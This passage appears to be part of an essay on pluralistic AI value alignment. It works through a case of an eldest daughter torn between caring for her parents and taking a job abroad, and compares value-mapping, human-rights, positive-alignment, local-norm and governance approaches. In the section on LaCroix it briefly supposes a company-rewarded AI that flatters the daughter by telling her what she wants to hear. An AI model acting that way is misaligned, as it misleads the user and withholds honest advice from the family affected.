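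| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave and pay for a carer | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | −12 | +4 |
| Leave and arrange nothing | −3 | −3 | +2 | +1 | −34 | −14 |

Both communities would reject leaving without any arrangements, so their dispute narrows to whether a paid carer is good enough.

Finally, the AI can help each side understand the other. To explain the villagers' view to port residents, it could use an example from their own lives that also involves both care and custom, such as bringing up a small child. Most port residents would not leave a two-year-old with an employee for five years, however good the employee was. The villagers feel much the same about leaving a frail parent with one.

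Explaining the daughter to her parents is harder, because the explanation also affects the relationship. *APRiL* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of social awareness in language models, includes a similar message. A daughter tells her mother that she is grateful and feels guilty, but that she wants a career in a big city and will not marry a well-off man from her hometown just to be married. The message scores 75. According to the judgment, it acknowledges the parents' sacrifices while explaining the daughter's plans and limits, but dwelling on guilt may encourage the parents to use their sacrifices as pressure, and the message has no concrete plan for continuing the discussion. A mapping would help with acknowledging the sacrifices and explaining the plans, but avoiding the pressure requires knowledge of this particular family.

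### Why the mapping does not make the choice

The totals for leaving with a carer in place are −12 in the village and +4 in the port. The effects and the pattern of conflict are the same in both, so the opposite verdicts come entirely from the communities' different priorities. Averaging those priorities gives −4, so the AI would tell everyone to stay.

The content of a value, or what people think it requires, can also change the verdict. *Only-child matching penalty in the marriage market* (2023) explains that Japanese law obliges adult children to support their parents, but in principle only with money, not by living with them or caring for them. Many people in Japan still regard care as a duty. If the villagers thought that sending money fully satisfied custom, the effect on conservation would be 0 instead of −2, and the village total would rise from −12 to +4. The villagers would then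 favour leaving, even though their priorities and the conflicts between their values had stayed the same.

Adding up the effects relies on the moral assumption that enough independence can outweigh devotion. A villager who considers the duty absolute would reject the calculation whatever its result.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses avoiding such sums by keeping every option that no other option beats, without ranking the ones kept. In the table, this rules out leaving without arrangements, because paying for a carer is at least as good for all four poles and better for two. The other two options remain. The paper's objection is that a system that has to act must still pick one of them. It can weight the values after all, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which does not scale.

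The obvious solution for the eldest child is to ask her, since the decision is hers and she only has to make it once. The AI still influences her through the order in which it mentions the losses, but it doesn't need its own ranking. An AI agent that assigns home carers to thousands of families can't refer every trade-off to a person, so it needs priorities that it can't get from any mapping.

### From a common pattern to an obligation

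If surveys found that people almost everywhere see a conflict between caring for parents and working abroad, it would not follow that an AI ought to favour either, or even that people are right to see a conflict. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls this kind of inference the naturalistic fallacy. It uses the philosopher Daniel Singer's formulation, that no valid argument has purely non-normative premises and a relevantly normative conclusion.

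*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers whether a general premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", could close the gap. The 2019 paper rejects a similar premise because people often behave badly. For example, most people cheat a little, and a machine should not copy that.

A pattern of conflicts can be objectionable too. Suppose the villagers think a daughter who takes a job abroad is betraying her parents, but a son who does the same is making a sacrifice for them. A model trained to reproduce this pattern would warn the eldest child about a conflict that it would not mention to her brother.

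Defenders of a relational method can reply that the pattern only has to supply facts. The AI could start from a normative premise that does not come from any survey, such as that an adviser should tell people what they would be giving up by their own standards. It would then need to know those standards, just as a doctor with a duty to warn patients needs to know a drug's side effects. Gabriel makes the related argument that, in practice, an AI can only be aligned with beliefs about value, not with value itself, and that this could still be best even if those beliefs do not track an underlying moral reality.

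This reply justifies telling the eldest child what the villagers and her friends think is at stake, but not a training penalty that pushes the AI's own decisions towards the human pattern. Such a penalty treats every departure from the pattern as a mistake, so a developer who wants it needs a separate argument that the pattern is good.

### Cruel families with ordinary structures

A cruel family, like the community that persecutes a minority, can have the same value structure as a decent one. If one family pleads with its eldest daughter to stay and another locks away its daughter's passport, both may see duty and independence as conflicting in the same way, so their value structures would not distinguish them.

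A list of shared values can also miss the difference between the two families, since both could say that they are protecting their daughter and honouring their elders. A defender of the relational method could enlarge the structure to include acts, as moral functionalists do when they connect moral terms to killing or suffering. The two families would then look different, because only one of them connects duty with confinement. But the AI would still not know which family was in the wrong without the judgment that confining an adult daughter is wrong, which is part of the content of a value system rather than its structure.

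The best reply is therefore to concede the point. Structure is then no longer a complete target, but it could still guide the AI in the many disputes where nobody is being cruel.

### Who chooses the systems, the data and the mapping

Someone had to build the mapping between the village and the port. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two levels of choice in any pluralistic method. First-order choices define values, measure them and build them into a system. Second-order choices settle who has the legitimate authority to make first-order choices, and through what process. Kasirzadeh's talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) lists several first-order questions that all arise for the eldest child.

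| First-order question | Possible answers in this case |
|---|---|
| What counts as a value? | Schwartz's four poles, or the villagers' own idea of devotion |
| Whose values count? | Those of all villagers, of ageing parents, or of people who have emigrated |
| How should researchers measure them? | Ratings, interviews or records of past decisions |
| How should the AI handle conflicts? | Add up weighted effects, look for a compromise, or leave the decision to her |

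Each answer could change the advice. Emigrants might say that custom has always allowed the eldest to leave if she sends money home, while ageing parents might deny it. In the talk, Kasirzadeh says that developers' answers to such questions look somewhat random but rest on unstated assumptions about what makes a choice legitimate. She suggests drawing on psychological theories, including Schwartz's theory of values and moral foundations theory, instead of just asking people what they prefer. That would give a relational method a firmer basis, but the two theories lead to different structures, so developers would also have to justify their choice of theory.

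Kasirzadeh also warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial pluralism hides a system that follows one set of values. An AI could do this even if it showed the eldest child one column headed "village" and another headed "port". If its developers translated devotion as "a preference for living near relatives", the village column would make staying look like a matter of taste, and the comparison would be decided in favor of the port's view before she read it.

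In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that AI systems usually treat people as separate individuals and a community as their sum, although in many societies a person is partly made up of relationships. The table of options above may have this bias, because it leaves out the idea that the parents' decline is part of the daughter's own loss. Schmer-Galunder also questions whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to interpret other people's values, since technical skill doesn't give them cultural understanding. She wants to move that authority to the communities affected.

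Every rival method faces these choices too, including one that starts from a list of rights. What a relational method can offer in reply is that ordinary people can check much of its work. A villager who reads the AI's account of devotion can say that it is wrong, and why, which is more than she could do with a reward function. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" based on her framework, which could record who chose the mapping and on what grounds. (These are different from the values cards in the moral graph.)

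People who can find a mistake may still lack the power to correct it. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, a paper with the same title as the talk, treats legitimacy as a separate dimension alongside the criteria, origin, measurement and aggregation of values. It argues that recent collective approaches remain "democratically suspect" even when they draw on values other than the developers' own. By this standard, inviting villagers to comment on the mapping would not be enough if the developer could ignore their comments.

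Kasirzadeh adds that pluralism has no single correct implementation, and that trying to converge on one would contradict pluralism. The same applies to mappings, so if the villagers and the emigrants each endorse a different account of devotion, the AI should tell the eldest child about both.

### Countries are not moral systems

A developer with little data would probably use a person's country as a stand-in for their moral system. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how well a person's country predicts how closely their stated values match those of language models. The Ghent University researchers put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

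For each question, the alignment score between a person and a model is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and a person's overall score is the average over all the questions. Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. For the other eight models, it explained between 15% and 22%. This was at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together, including education, income and religion. Combining country with these characteristics explained up to 42.8%, so more than half of the variation remained even in the best case.

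The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social mix, so country was not merely a proxy for the other characteristics. Sweden's residents matched the models best and Bulgaria's matched them worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The largest gap within any one social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims.

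When the researchers used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less of the variation for six of the ten models, and much less than the social characteristics did. Country may therefore matter more for opinions on public issues, such as gay rights or the European Union, than for the broad values on the circle.

However, the scores measure people's agreement with a model, so these percentages don't show how much people's country explains their values. For example, one question is whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. If a model picks the middle of the five answers, a person who strongly agrees and a person who strongly disagrees both score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Two countries with opposite views could then have the same average score. Mistral Large often picked middle answers, which may partly explain why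 country mattered least for that model.

Researchers who study values disagree about how much nations matter. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as powerful cultural units. The Ghent results give some support to both sides, because a person's country is too informative to ignore but is a poor guide to that person's values.

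People in the same society can disagree about filial duty. In a 1990 survey in Japan, 72% of respondents called children's support for their parents a good custom, a natural duty or unavoidable, while 12% called it a bad norm. An AI that assumed every Japanese user accepted the duty would have been wrong about roughly one person in eight, or more. Residents of the invented port differ too. Their average favours leaving, but the total is exactly 0 for the resident who rates conservation 5 and openness 7.

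The best reply to this objection is that a relational method doesn't have to treat nations as units. The AI could use the value circle as a first guess about which of the eldest child's values conflict. It could then ask her whether support means money or presence and what her siblings could take on, and give her answers more weight than her nationality.

Asking models to speak for a country instead of asking people is less promising. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. For China, the similarity to real survey answers was 0.60 when the model just picked an option, 0.68 when it reasoned first, and 0.65 when it wrote something longer, such as an editorial. The error ranges overlap, but the three formats ranked in the same order for all four countries.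 Of the longer pieces written for China, 40% took no clear position. A moral system built from such answers would partly reflect the format of the prompt.

### The same case under four other approaches

Human rights are the best-developed example of content that different value systems share. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes them as a basis for alignment because different moral traditions can endorse them for their own reasons. The paper responds to the charge that human rights are a Western imposition by arguing that African, Islamic and Confucian traditions also offer some support for them, and that anti-colonial movements have used them against outside powers.

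The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave one's country and a right to security in old age. The first rules out locking away the daughter's passport. The second gives her parents a claim to support, but the main duty to meet such claims often falls on the state, and the Declaration does not make the eldest child responsible. The daughter could respect everyone's rights either by staying or by leaving with a carer in place, so rights alone do not determine which she should do. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept such limits, describing respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

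Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues suggest in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that organisations could anchor an AI to values that recur across cultures. Their examples are bodily and psychological safety, forming relationships, exercising agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. For the eldest child, taking the job would serve her agency, while staying would serve her relationships and her parents' safety, so these values conflict and don't settle which she should choose.

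Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that people do not all accept these values or agree on what they mean, and that designing an AI involves an "inescapable exercise in normative choice" when values fundamentally conflict. They also want systems that can represent several ideas of a good life and reason about trade-offs among them, and a mapping between moral systems could help with this. But they would anchor AI to values that at least do not rule out liberty and pluralism. A villager who thinks that the eldest simply has to stay might feel that this choice of values had settled the argument against her.

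*Societal and technological progress* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues, compares society to a patchwork quilt whose communities have different ideas of appropriate behaviour, and discusses how they can live together. An AI that followed local norms would give the eldest child a clearer answer, but the answer would depend on where she asked, because she belongs to two communities. It would tell her to stay if she asked in the village, and to go if she asked in the port.

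Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist. They argue that societies need good ways to learn, adapt and resolve conflicts whatever their norms, just as a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern. This suggests helping the family negotiate, perhaps over a two-year limit on the job or a fairer division of care among the siblings. A relational method could help by showing which concessions each side would mind least. However, Leibo and colleagues mainly want to stop conflict from escalating, and a family can also be peaceful because the daughter has given up arguing.

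*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by Travis LaCroix, treats alignment as a question of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. Misalignment can come from poorly specified objectives, people's inability to check what a system does, or conflicts between the people it affects. All three could arise here. A company that rewards its AI for pleasing users may get one that tells the daughter what she wants to hear. Neither she nor her parents can see why it gave that advice. The parents, who may have the most to lose, are not the AI's users and have no say in how it works.

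LaCroix concludes that institutions must let affected people inspect and contest AI systems. He argues that fair procedures for choosing values are not enough, because the resulting objectives may still be poor and the system opaque. His approach addresses the question of authority that the other three leave open, but it works slowly. The eldest child has to answer her employer by the end of the month, and any improvements to the AI might come only in time to help someone else in her position.

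### Fixed protections around a relational method

These approaches serve different purposes, so a developer could combine them. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest human rights as a baseline that people can build on for particular contexts. Laukkonen and colleagues want base models that reflect universal values where possible and that communities can adapt. Either baseline could set limits on a method that maps values, though neither group proposes this.

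In such a combination, fixed protections would come first. If the father asks how to hide the job offer from his daughter, the AI refuses, even if the request fits the village's values. If the daughter wants to leave tonight without telling anyone, and one parent cannot eat without help, the AI insists on arranging care before it helps her pack. After ruling out such options, the AI uses the mapping to explain what would be lost under each remaining option, and the daughter decides. People from both communities can challenge both the protections and the mapping.

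This deals with much of the problem of cruel systems, and it uses the common pattern only as information. Somebody still has to choose, though. The developer has to justify a list of protections as well as a mapping, and a mistake in the list would do more damage than one in the mapping, because the AI applies the list to everybody and the eldest child cannot overrule it.

Protections may also conflict. If the AI had to bring about both the daughter's freedom to leave and her parents' security, it might be unable to do both. Wording the protections as limits on what the AI does, instead of as goals it must achieve, would avoid many of these conflicts, because limits are easier to satisfy together. For example, the AI can refuse to help anyone confine the daughter and also refuse to help her abandon someone who depends on her.

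The hardest question is how much the protections should cover. If protecting agency means protecting people from all social pressure, the AI will dismiss the villagers' case before comparing anything. It would then be applying the port's morality while politely describing the village's, which is close to what Kasirzadeh calls value-washing. If the protections cover only force and fraud, they miss some serious harm.

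Suppose the father says that he will never speak to his daughter again if she goes. Many port residents would call this coercion, while many villagers would call it grief. Under wide protections, the AI would refuse to help him write the letter, whereas under narrow ones it would help him and treat the lost relationship as one of the drawbacks of leaving. The mapping can't settle where the limit belongs, because the two communities would put it in different places. Until people with the authority to set the limit do so, the AI should at least tell the daughter that the village and the port disagree about whether her father's threat is coercion.
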